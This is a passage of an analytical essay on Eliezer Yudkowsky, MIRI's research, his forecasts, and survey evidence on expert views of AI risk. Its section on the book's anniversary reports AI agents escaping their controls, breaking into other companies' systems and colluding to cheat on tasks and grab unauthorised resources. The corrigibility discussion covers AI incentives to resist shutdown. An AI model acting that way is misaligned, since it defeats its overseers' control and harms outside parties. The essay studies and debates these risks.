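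Alton overstates Yudkowsky's role in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, by calling him a key thinker behind the movement and its founders. The founders began in Oxford with a focus on global poverty, influenced by the philosopher Peter Singer. Yudkowsky's considerable influence came later, through readers of his who joined the movement in its early years and helped persuade it to spend heavily on AI risk.

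### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that developers train modern AI systems without understanding what goes on inside them, and so cannot choose the systems' goals. They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth, and they call for an international treaty to stop its development.

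The book reached a much larger audience than anything MIRI had produced before. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* that the book became a New York Times bestseller, with endorsements from Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Mark Ruffalo. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recommended it in a blog post of the same name, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and conceded "having failed to see as far ahead as they did". He wrote this even though he had arranged to debate Soares that same weekend on orthogonality, one of the main supports of the book's case.

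Other readers close to the subject were less convinced. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine, found the book more accessible and up to date than the pair's earlier writing but less coherent, and she complained that the two men had not revised their views in response to how AI had developed. Her review is quoted in a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*. Goertzel titled his reply *Why "everyone dies" gets AGI all wrong*. Roose, in DT Next, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 10% and saw essentially no chance of the treaty happening.

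Scott Alexander, a blogger whose early audience came largely from LessWrong, asked MIRI why donors should support it now that other safety groups had Harvard graduates and Geoffrey Hinton. He writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander describes most people in AI safety, including himself, as uncertain and confused by comparison. MIRI's answer fairly describes what the book he was reviewing offers, though that clarity is valuable only if the book's conclusion is right.

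The book's good sales and famous endorsements show that its argument reached a wide audience, but they are not evidence that it is correct. Yudkowsky told Roose that he would call the book a success if it contributed to a treaty shutting AI down, and no such treaty exists.

### What people call him

In March 2023, TIME published an article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on rogue data centres. The author's note described him as a "decision theorist" who had worked on aligning AGI since 2001 and was "widely regarded as a founder of the field". "The field" here means AGI alignment, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean AI or AGI research as a whole, which had existed for decades before he wrote anything. Author's notes usually draw on what the author supplies, so this one is weaker evidence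 than an independent judgement.

Independent writers say something similar. Astral Codex Ten calls MIRI "the original AI safety org", and Roose writes that Yudkowsky "more or less invented" the field of AI safety. The qualification is sensible because Good wrote in the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine would be humanity's last invention only if it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Yudkowsky claims to have turned this worry into a subject people could devote their careers to.

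Calling Yudkowsky a "decision theorist" is accurate but leaves out AI, the source of his reputation. Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent should choose, and he has written on it with colleagues at MIRI. Many news reports call him an "AI researcher". He does research about AI, but most readers will imagine someone who designs or trains AI systems, and none of the systems in general use is his work.

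In February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders' office announced a trip to speak with "AI leaders" in *Sanders to Meet with AI Leaders in California*, and complained that a handful of billionaires were making decisions behind closed doors. On 4 March, Sanders posted a video on X and wrote that he had gone to Silicon Valley to ask "some of the leading AI experts" whether AI would become smarter than humans and endanger them. The video's still image shows Yudkowsky speaking. A screenshot of the post appears in Gyges (2026), *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, an article openly hostile to Yudkowsky, but the post's wording and date are plain in the image.

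The announcement called the people in question leaders, while the video called them leading experts, and neither phrase fits Yudkowsky well without an explanation. He runs no AI company, but he has spent longer than almost anyone on the question Sanders asked. "Expert on the dangers of AI" would therefore at least name the right subject, although people dispute how good his answers are. The same problem affects The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which mentions a viral Sanders video on superhuman AI featuring Jeffrey Ladish. Ladish directs an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, which is also different from leading the research that produces AI.

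Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* drew the distinction better later that month. It called Hinton and Bengio "legendary AI researchers" and described Yudkowsky only as having "started writing" about catastrophic risks in the early 2000s. This is correct but omits the institute and the website, without which his writing would have had much less effect.

The five senses of "leader" describe Yudkowsky's role more exactly than any of these labels. He coined the term "Friendly AI" and was among the first to work on the problem full time. He co-founded MIRI and founded LessWrong, both of which still exist. His strongest claim to leadership is that he set questions for others. Bostrom, Russell and Norvig all took up his problem, and researchers who reject his conclusions still argue about whether a capable machine's goals would be good by default. He is widely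 recognized, but mostly by journalists, technology executives and his own readers. He has won no major scientific prize, and the Center for AI Safety did not list him among its AI scientists.

All of these claims are much stronger for alignment than for AGI. Within the AGI community, Yudkowsky was an early contributor and then a critic, and nobody building AGI today works from his 2002 design. His technical work is hardest to assess because it consists mainly of mathematical and philosophical papers about machines that did not exist when he and his colleagues wrote them.

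## How Yudkowsky's research and predictions have been judged

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy carried out the most thorough outside review of MIRI's mathematical research to help decide how much money to give the institute. It found the work hard to assess because MIRI was outside academia, its papers often didn't belong to any established subfield, and few people clearly had the background to judge them. Yudkowsky wrote none of the papers under review, so the verdict applies to the research programme he helped set up and only indirectly to his own work.

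### The 2016 review

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would probably contribute. This also excluded older papers that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, an Open Philanthropy adviser, might have helped to write.

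Four of the results were about logical uncertainty. Real reasoners don't know every logical consequence of what they know, although standard probability theory assumes they do. For example, someone who knows how to calculate π may not know its billionth digit, but can sensibly give each digit from 0 to 9 a 10% chance. MIRI wanted a general theory for assigning such probabilities. The remaining paper was about reflective reasoning, or how a computer system can reason reliably about programs like itself, including an improved version it might build.

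Each of the four written papers was read by two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Olah and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran its grants on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought the research mattered. The fifth result was still confidential, so MIRI presented it only to Dewey and Christiano, who were its only reviewers.

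The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. At least seven people wrote the four papers, so this was a low estimate of their output, although they also had other work. The exception was "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which added a form of reflective reasoning to HOL, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done this work.

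The advisers also doubted that the research would make AI safer even if it succeeded. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading systems are built on deep learning, so events have moved towards the case in which the advisers expected MIRI's research to help least.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, which was still the largest grant MIRI had received. One reason for the grant was that MIRI had described in detail the problem of giving AI the right goals as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention to it. The decision-makers and advisers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some money for that. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior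 staff had spent on the review.

Open Philanthropy was also unsure of its verdict. Christiano had thought about these problems longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. He may have understood it better, or been more sympathetic because he had worked with MIRI's researchers.

Open Philanthropy had reservations about MIRI partly because it believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. If so, this effect offsets some of the credit for raising the problem early.

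### What MIRI had expected

Before the reviewers started, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had written down the chance he gave of an outside reviewer calling each paper good, bad or "meh". He published these predictions in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares 2016).

| Paper | Chance of "good" | Chance of "bad" | What reviewers thought |
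|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 20% | One was unexcited by the problem, the other "not extremely impressed" |
| Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays | 8% | 35% | One found gaps in the main proof, the other thought it added very little |
| Optimal Predictors | 25% | 40% | Very mixed |
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 10% | 25% | Technically impressive |

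Soares correctly predicted that most reviewers would be lukewarm, but he had given the best-received paper only a 10% chance of a good review. He had also said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found serious technical flaws. The reviewer who found gaps in a proof said the results could not be relied on as they stood, though the proof could probably be repaired with considerable effort. Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, posted clarifications.

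MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and most of the criticisms as reasonable. But it had warned beforehand that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer conversations, whether or not the research had made progress. That warning makes the poor reviews weaker evidence against the research, though not evidence in its favour. Open Philanthropy could not think of a much better way to check whether it had made progress.

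Soares reprinted an email in which Yudkowsky, writing before the reviews, gave his own reasons. He thought alignment research at that stage was valuable mainly for stating problems clearly enough for people to see that nobody had solved them. He expected the methods that eventually worked to have very simple cores, and he expected a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years to think "Oh I could have thought of that". He considered a difficult proof a bad sign, if anything, because it showed that MIRI was still confused about the subject. On this view, an unimpressed professor is no cause for concern, but a professor would react the same way to a simple idea that was useless.

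In a review, one adviser gave double Q-learning as an example of the kind of research the advisers would have preferred. Q-learning, a popular method for training AI by trial and error, tends to overestimate how good its options are. Other researchers had developed double Q-learning to correct this, and it improved the performance of real systems. Soares agreed that the work was valuable but thought mainstream researchers would do such work anyway, so MIRI could add more by working on problems they were likely to ignore.

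Soares traced most of the disagreement to two beliefs. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning a very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more optimistic that basic research could change what kind of transformative AI came first. The second belief looks wrong so far, since there is no sign that MIRI's mathematics diverted anyone from deep learning. Whether his pessimism about alignment was justified is still unknown. If Soares was right about that, the failure to divert the field is dangerous for everyone, which helps to explain why he and Yudkowsky later gave up on a technical solution arriving in time and began calling for a halt.

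### Logical induction

The confidential fifth result was "logical induction", which MIRI published later in 2016. Scott Garrabrant was the lead author, and Yudkowsky was not a co-author. The result grew out of two of the papers that had not impressed reviewers. "Inductive Coherence" showed how to assign probabilities that respect logical relationships. For example, two claims that cannot both be true must have probabilities that total at most 100%, even if nobody knows which is false. "Asymptotic Convergence" showed how to learn from patterns, so that someone who has seen many digits of π will consider a distant digit as likely to be 3 as 5. The simplest ways of doing these two things turned out to be incompatible, which Soares considered more interesting than either paper alone.

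Logical induction does both by imitating a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is proved and nothing if it is disproved, so a price of 30 cents amounts to a probability of 30%. Simple computer programs act as traders, each trying to profit from some mistake in the prices. If the prices didn't reflect the pattern in π's digits, for example, a trader could profit repeatedly by buying underpriced shares in statements about the digits and selling overpriced ones. Garrabrant and colleagues showed how to set prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In the long run, such prices have to be consistent with logic and reflect patterns.

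The method is far too slow for practical use. Soares had defended the earlier papers against the same complaint by pointing out that the best existing theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all, so even an absurdly slow method was progress. That is a fair defence of a contribution to the theory of reasoning, but it does not address the advisers' doubt about whether such a theory would help anyone make a neural network safe.

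### Yudkowsky's own technical papers

Yudkowsky had helped to pose the problem behind the best-received paper in the review. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a MIRI report on "tiling agents", systems that build successors like themselves. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a successor with the same rule. One natural argument for building it is that whatever the successor proves must be true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. The AI could trust a successor that used a weaker logic, but the logic would then weaken with each generation until little was left.

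Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers who commented on this problem doubted that it would matter in practice. Real systems use rules of thumb more than proofs, and people trust their own reasoning without solving Löb's problem. One adviser suggested adding axioms that would let the AI trust a fixed number of generations. Soares replied that this would leave the underlying problem unsolved, and that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if the ideal it approximates doesn't work. His reply is plausible in general, but nobody has traced a fault in a deep-learning system to Löb's theorem.

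Yudkowsky's 2015 paper on "corrigibility", with Soares, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, is closer to problems that AI developers have now. It appeared at an AAAI workshop. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. Most goals give an AI a reason to prevent this, because of instrumental convergence. Armstrong's idea, "utility indifference", was to adjust the goal so that the AI expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the switch. The AI then has no reason to stop people from pressing the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to include one in any new AI it builds.

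The paper left the problem unsolved. In the email that Soares reprinted, Yudkowsky said that Armstrong's original proposal had completely failed but was still considerable progress, because a student who knew about it would not make the same mistake. By that standard the paper did fairly well. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley soon published its own analysis of when a machine would let people switch it off, and people who train AI agents still work on the question.

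His main contribution to philosophy is *Functional Decision Theory*, which he and Soares posted online in 2017. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor shows you a closed box and an open one containing $1,000. You may take both, or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty.

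According to causal decision theory, which many philosophers accept, the right choice is to take both boxes, since your choice cannot change what is already in them. But people who do this nearly always leave with only $1,000. According to evidential decision theory, the right choice is whichever would be the best news, so its followers take one box and get the million. But this rule leads to bad choices in other cases. If a gene caused both a harmless habit and a disease, giving up the habit would be good news about your genes but would not improve your health.

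Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a rule that gets both cases right. Under their theory, you choose as if you were setting the result of your decision procedure everywhere it operates, including inside the predictor's model of you. You therefore take one box. You also keep the harmless habit, because your decision procedure has no effect on your genes. The same reasoning lets two identical AI programs cooperate when each would otherwise gain by betraying the other, because both will make the same decision.

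The theory is harder to defend when both boxes are transparent. You can see the million dollars, and it will stay there whatever you do. Under functional decision theory, you should still leave the $1,000 behind. Its defenders point out that people who are disposed to leave it are the ones who find a million dollars in front of them. Causal decision theorists reply that this shows only that the disposition was profitable to have, and that someone who already has the million gains nothing by refusing another thousand. I think this objection is strong if the theory is meant to determine which act is rational. It matters less to someone designing a machine, because the designer does choose the machine's disposition in advance.

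The theory also has a gap. Comparing two options means asking what would happen if a fixed calculation had a different result, which is like asking what would follow if 7 + 5 were 13. Soares acknowledged in 2016 that at least one of these cases is logically impossible and that reasoning about it requires a theory of logical uncertainty. The approach had won few advocates among professional philosophers by 2017.

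Citation counts don't help much in judging Yudkowsky's research, because he published most of his ideas in blog posts and people usually discuss them in other blog posts, which the counts tend to miss. Many of the citations he does have are to his 2008 chapter on AI risk and his chapter with Bostrom on ethics. Authors often cite these chapters as early statements of a concern rather than for a result.

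MIRI also came to think less of its own research. In late 2020 it announced that a programme begun in 2017, much of it unpublished, had progressed more slowly than it had hoped, and that it was looking for a different strategy. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* listed a communications team and a governance team, both working towards an international halt to the race for superintelligence. This change suggests that MIRI no longer expected its mathematics to solve the problem in time.

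### Garfinkel's case against relying on his forecasts

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treated human extinction from AI as virtually certain. Two months later, the AI risk researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other clever person who had studied the subject for a long time. Garfinkel worried that newcomers were becoming frightened because of who Yudkowsky was. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent, which he still considered extremely high.

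He gave six examples. The first two are predictions with dates, and both failed. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and fear of it made him want to build superintelligence quickly. In 2001 he apparently thought that his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute began developing a programming language called Flare for the job. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could.

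Garfinkel admits that it may be unfair to bring up the nanotechnology forecast, because Yudkowsky was very young when he made it. Garfinkel includes it because it closely resembles the later forecast. In both cases, Yudkowsky was confident that a new technology would soon kill everyone, and few other people agreed. The forecasts are similar, but Yudkowsky made the later one after more than 20 years of further thought. The 2001 forecast is harder to excuse as a youthful guess, since donors were paying for the project. A post from about 2005 suggests that he still expected a handful of brilliant programmers to be enough.

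The third example comes from a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson that began in 2008. Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement": a small team has a few deep insights and writes a program clever enough to reprogram itself, which leads to an intelligence explosion. He noted that a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte, and that a fairly small change in design seems to separate people from chimpanzees. Hanson thought he was underrating computing power and "content", roughly meaning data.

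Hanson was closer to the truth about how AI developed. Companies built today's models with enormous amounts of computing power and text. The point about genes does not contradict this, since a short program can still need a vast amount of computation to learn anything. But neither man foresaw deep learning, and Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to write common sense into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

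Garfinkel makes Yudkowsky's forecast sound more extreme than it was. He writes that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly rise by 20 orders of magnitude in little more than a week. According to Garfinkel's own footnote, that figure was Hanson's, and Yudkowsky replied that it "doesn't sound right" except perhaps at the very end, after an AI had nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected AI to take some years to reach the critical point. His forecast that it would then improve explosively hasn't been tested in its full form, because nobody has yet built a system that redesigns itself without human help.

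Garfinkel's next two examples concern Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky recalls that in the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%. Garfinkel thinks the arguments available then had too many gaps to support such a high figure. They assumed a sudden jump in AI's abilities, which many researchers no longer expect. Garfinkel also criticises a 2016 talk that relied on "coherence arguments". These start from a theorem that an agent with consistent preferences acts as though it were maximising some quantity. Critics such as the alignment researcher Rohin Shah reply that almost any behaviour maximises something, so the theorem does not show that an AI will pursue dangerous goals. Garfinkel presents both examples as disputable.

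The last complaint is that Yudkowsky has not publicly taken these failures into account. He has disowned everything he wrote before 2003, but according to Garfinkel, he explains this by discussing how slow he was to see the danger of AI and says little about his bad forecasts.

Garfinkel calls the examples "cherry-picked" and expects that a full survey would look better. He had not properly read some of the early technical work he criticises, and he put the chance that he would need to correct something in the post at about 50%. The first two examples do show that Yudkowsky has been very confident and wrong, but a list of misses can't measure how often he is right. His 2008 warning that a trained machine may learn a different goal from the one its designers intended has held up well, and a full survey would have to include it.

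The longest reply came from Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but called Garfinkel's conclusion "transparently false". He argued that people who do pioneering work will always have mixed records, and that most people with clean records have never made a bold claim. He recommended correcting for the overconfidence and then taking Yudkowsky's general outlook seriously. Garfinkel answered that he was questioning only Yudkowsky's ability to give accurate probabilities, which he considered separate from being an unusually original thinker.

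Ngo thought that the exact probability rarely affects a decision. Shah disagreed, citing money spent on preventing engineered pandemics. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, that money matters in only one future out of 10,000, whereas with a 50% chance it matters in half of them. The disagreement therefore matters in practice to anyone who would act on Yudkowsky's number. Garfinkel's evidence is more relevant to whether they should than Ngo's praise for originality, which has no bearing on it.

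### The olympiad bet

Garfinkel's two clearest examples were over 20 years old. A newer forecast came out of Yudkowsky's argument with Christiano in November 2021 about how smoothly AI would progress. They looked for a question they disagreed on that would be settled soon, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in any of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

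In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each earned a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Willison (2025) notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both solved the first five problems and missed the sixth. A comment under Christiano's post reports that he confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky won, but he had also thought a gold medal unlikely, giving it a chance of about 16% to Christiano's 8%. Christiano had worked out in advance that if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky should earn one "bit" of credit for having given it twice the probability. This meant that someone who had trusted the two men equally might now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because the 92% chance he gave that outcome was not much higher than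 Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano later added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully and that it would be reasonable to change one's opinion of them less than this.

Christiano did better on a related forecast. He gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years, and Yudkowsky did not give a number. Christiano normally counted problem 6 as the hardest, but he used problem 3 instead if it was about combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, when a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Both systems missed problem 6 in 2025.

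The bet tested only a small part of the two men's disagreement. Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, so he did not consider the bet trivial. But he also described it as mostly a test of his intuition about a field in which he had never worked. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a gold medal a higher probability than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky underestimated AI, though by less than Christiano did, and this has remained the usual mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly all groups of forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, underestimated it the most.

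### Predictions that nobody can score yet

A forecast is easy to score if it includes an event, a date, and a probability. The olympiad forecast included all three. The nanotechnology and 2001 AGI forecasts had dates, which was enough to show that they were wrong. Most of Yudkowsky's later predictions are about what will happen once AI greatly exceeds people, and they have no date.

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find more bets, but the timing of a payout was a problem. Christiano expected the world economy to double within some four-year period before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky thought this less likely. But Yudkowsky could win only when the end was too close for the economy to double first, and Christiano admitted that paying out right before the end of the world was "kind of unsatisfying".

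MIRI's forecasts of when such AI will arrive are also loose. In *The Problem*, a statement Yudkowsky co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. Almost any arrival date before 2045 is consistent with that forecast.

The central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If that comes true, nobody will be left to confirm the prediction. Refuting it would require building such a machine and seeing people survive, but Yudkowsky and Soares want to forbid anyone from building one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) treat the book as the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom and criticize it as untestable. They have a stake in the question, since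 critics accuse their own company, which works on automating jobs, of helping to destroy the world. Their criticism is still fair when applied to the final outcome.

The steps leading to that outcome are easier to test. Lawfare identifies three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Experiments on existing models provide evidence on the first question, and part of the answer to the third is already observable. In *More Was Possible*, Collier finds premises in the book that Yudkowsky and Soares do not fully explain. This makes it harder to tell what evidence they would accept against those premises.

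On the book's first anniversary, 16 September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien listed the year's events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown hacking ability previously associated with governments. In May, AI agents at OpenAI began to escape their controls, and by July they were breaking into other companies' systems. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and to get resources and internet access they were not meant to have.

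These incidents are good evidence for the book's premise that developers cannot reliably choose what their systems will try to do, but much weaker evidence for its conclusion. The agents did not defeat the people who ran them, and according to the anniversary post, whole populations of agents were wiped out and restarted over the summer. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence could not be wiped out so easily, and no incident involving a weaker system can test that claim.

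## Whether standing in AI research gives authority about its dangers

Nobody can yet check Yudkowsky's main prediction against events, so many people judge it by who believes it. Some dismiss him because he has never built an AI system, and others trust him because he has worried about the subject for longer than almost anyone. Both groups are deciding whether to defer to him, which means accepting his conclusion because of who he is, without checking his argument. Everyone has to defer sometimes. Patients who have never studied anatomy can reasonably trust a surgeon, because hospitals can count how many of the surgeon's patients recover. Nobody can keep a similar count for people who predict the effects of superintelligence.

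### Builders and outsiders

The usual argument for ignoring people like Yudkowsky goes as follows:

1. A person can judge the dangers of a technology only if they know how to build it.
2. Only AI researchers and engineers know how to build a leading AI system.
3. Yudkowsky and many others who warn about AI are not among them.
4. So the public should discount their warnings.

Some people who don't build AI systems can still judge their dangers. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently. People acquire interactional expertise by talking for years with those who do the work. Collins could not have built a gravitational wave detector, but he had spent decades studying the physicists who look for these waves and could follow their arguments. In a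 2006 test, he and one of them answered the same technical questions, and nine other physicists read the answers without names. Seven couldn't tell which were Collins's, and two mistook him for the physicist.

Lacking a degree is also weak evidence that someone lacks expertise. Collins and Evans cite the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, whose land was contaminated by fallout from the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Government scientists ignored much of what the farmers knew about how the sheep grazed. The scientists at first expected restrictions on selling sheep to last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted over 20 years.

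People who build AI often know less than the argument assumes. OpenAI's engineers, for example, did not intend their agents to break into other companies' systems. Most researchers also specialise. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who draws a comparison with software, where a developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert.

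If standing in AI research gives authority about its dangers, Yudkowsky lacks that authority, but Hinton and Bengio have it, and they have given similar warnings. Anyone who discounts Yudkowsky for being an outsider should therefore listen to them instead of dismissing the worry.

A forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe needs expertise from several fields, because it combines several claims:

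- **How present systems behave, and how well developers control them.** Machine-learning researchers and engineers work on this every day.
- **How fast AI will improve.** This depends on research, but also on chips, electricity and investment.
- **Whether a much more capable system would have harmful goals.** Alignment researchers study this, but only on weaker systems.
- **Whether people could stop it.** The relevant specialists work in computer security, biology and defence.
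- **What governments and companies would do in the meantime.** This is a matter for political scientists and historians.

Nobody can do the work of all these fields, so anyone who gives a single figure for the chance of extinction, whether Hinton or Yudkowsky, is relying mostly on interactional expertise. The views of people who build AI systems deserve extra weight on how present systems behave, and much less on how the United States and China would respond to a crisis.

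### Long study of the danger

Yudkowsky's admirers sometimes argue in the opposite direction:

1. People who have studied a question for longer usually have better answers to it.
2. Yudkowsky has studied the danger of AI for longer than almost anyone.
3. So other people should adopt his estimate of the danger.

Practice improves judgement mainly when people learn of their mistakes quickly. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who has spent 25 years thinking about extinction has had no such correction. Yudkowsky's shorter-range predictions have a mixed record. Most people who devote decades to a danger found it alarming at the start, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than it looks.

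Long study produces better arguments even when it doesn't produce better forecasts, and a newcomer's first objection is usually one that Yudkowsky answered years ago. That is a good reason to read him but not to adopt his estimate of the risk, especially since other people who have studied the subject for many years disagree with him, and deferring to experience doesn't settle which of them to follow. Christiano, for example, has put the chance of doom shortly after human-level AI at about 50%, while Yudkowsky considers it close to certain.

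### What AI experts know about safety research

If study leads people towards greater concern, researchers who know the safety literature should be more worried than those who don't. To look for this pattern, Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Invitees needed only one published paper or a year's experience in a machine-learning job. The survey received 111 responses.

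Many respondents did not know basic terms such as instrumental convergence, one of the main ideas behind Yudkowsky's warnings. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name, and only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Field describes the link as strong, but the correlation was only −0.23, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Some of the comparisons also depend on very few people. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Only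 about 25 respondents knew the term, so the 15% represents about four people.

Worried people are more likely to read about safety, so even a strong correlation would not show that learning about it makes people worried. Field tried to test this directly by randomly assigning participants one of four short readings. Three were about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. A randomized experiment is better evidence about causes than a correlation, but a few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for years of study.

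Researchers may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the respondents, 51%, agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence means. The safety researchers, in turn, knew slightly less than the others about standard machine-learning concepts. These results give a little support both to the builders' complaint that their critics don't know the technology and to the critics' complaint about the builders.

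### How the choice of experts changes the answer

Field's results show that what experts appear to think about AI's dangers depends on who counts as an expert. Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers tended to disagree, averaging 1.57, while academics (3.27) and people in industry (3.57) leaned slightly towards agreement. The safety researchers' average is especially unreliable because the sample was apparently tiny. All nine of the averages that Field published for them are whole numbers divided by seven, which suggests that only seven people answered. Most of this group came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

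In the best-known survey, Grace and colleagues wrote in 2023 to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. In one version of the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures.

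Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to the survey's connections with effective altruism, complaining that the movement's interest in speculative futures distracts from present harms such as discrimination. A more direct threat to the result would be a higher response rate among worried researchers. Grace answers this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, explaining that the invitation did not mention risk and that the team paid participants. She also looked separately at respondents who had hardly ever thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was 5% too.

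Some researchers refuse to take part because of their opinions, and Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that they might make up 10% of those who did not reply, which is fewer than 9% of everyone contacted. If they would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, the true median would be roughly the current 45th percentile, which AI Impacts also puts at 5%. Under these assumptions, a modest boycott would not explain the result.

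A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, existential threats were not the researchers' main concern. The team also complained that the range of opinion among researchers is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", as Tech Brew (2025) reports. The team's findings are compatible with those of Grace and colleagues, because someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending civilisation can still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

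At the other extreme, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose median estimate was between 40% and 60% before the event. The paper attributes much of the gap to the kind of people who choose to attend such an event, though the question was also worded slightly differently.

| Survey | Who took part | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
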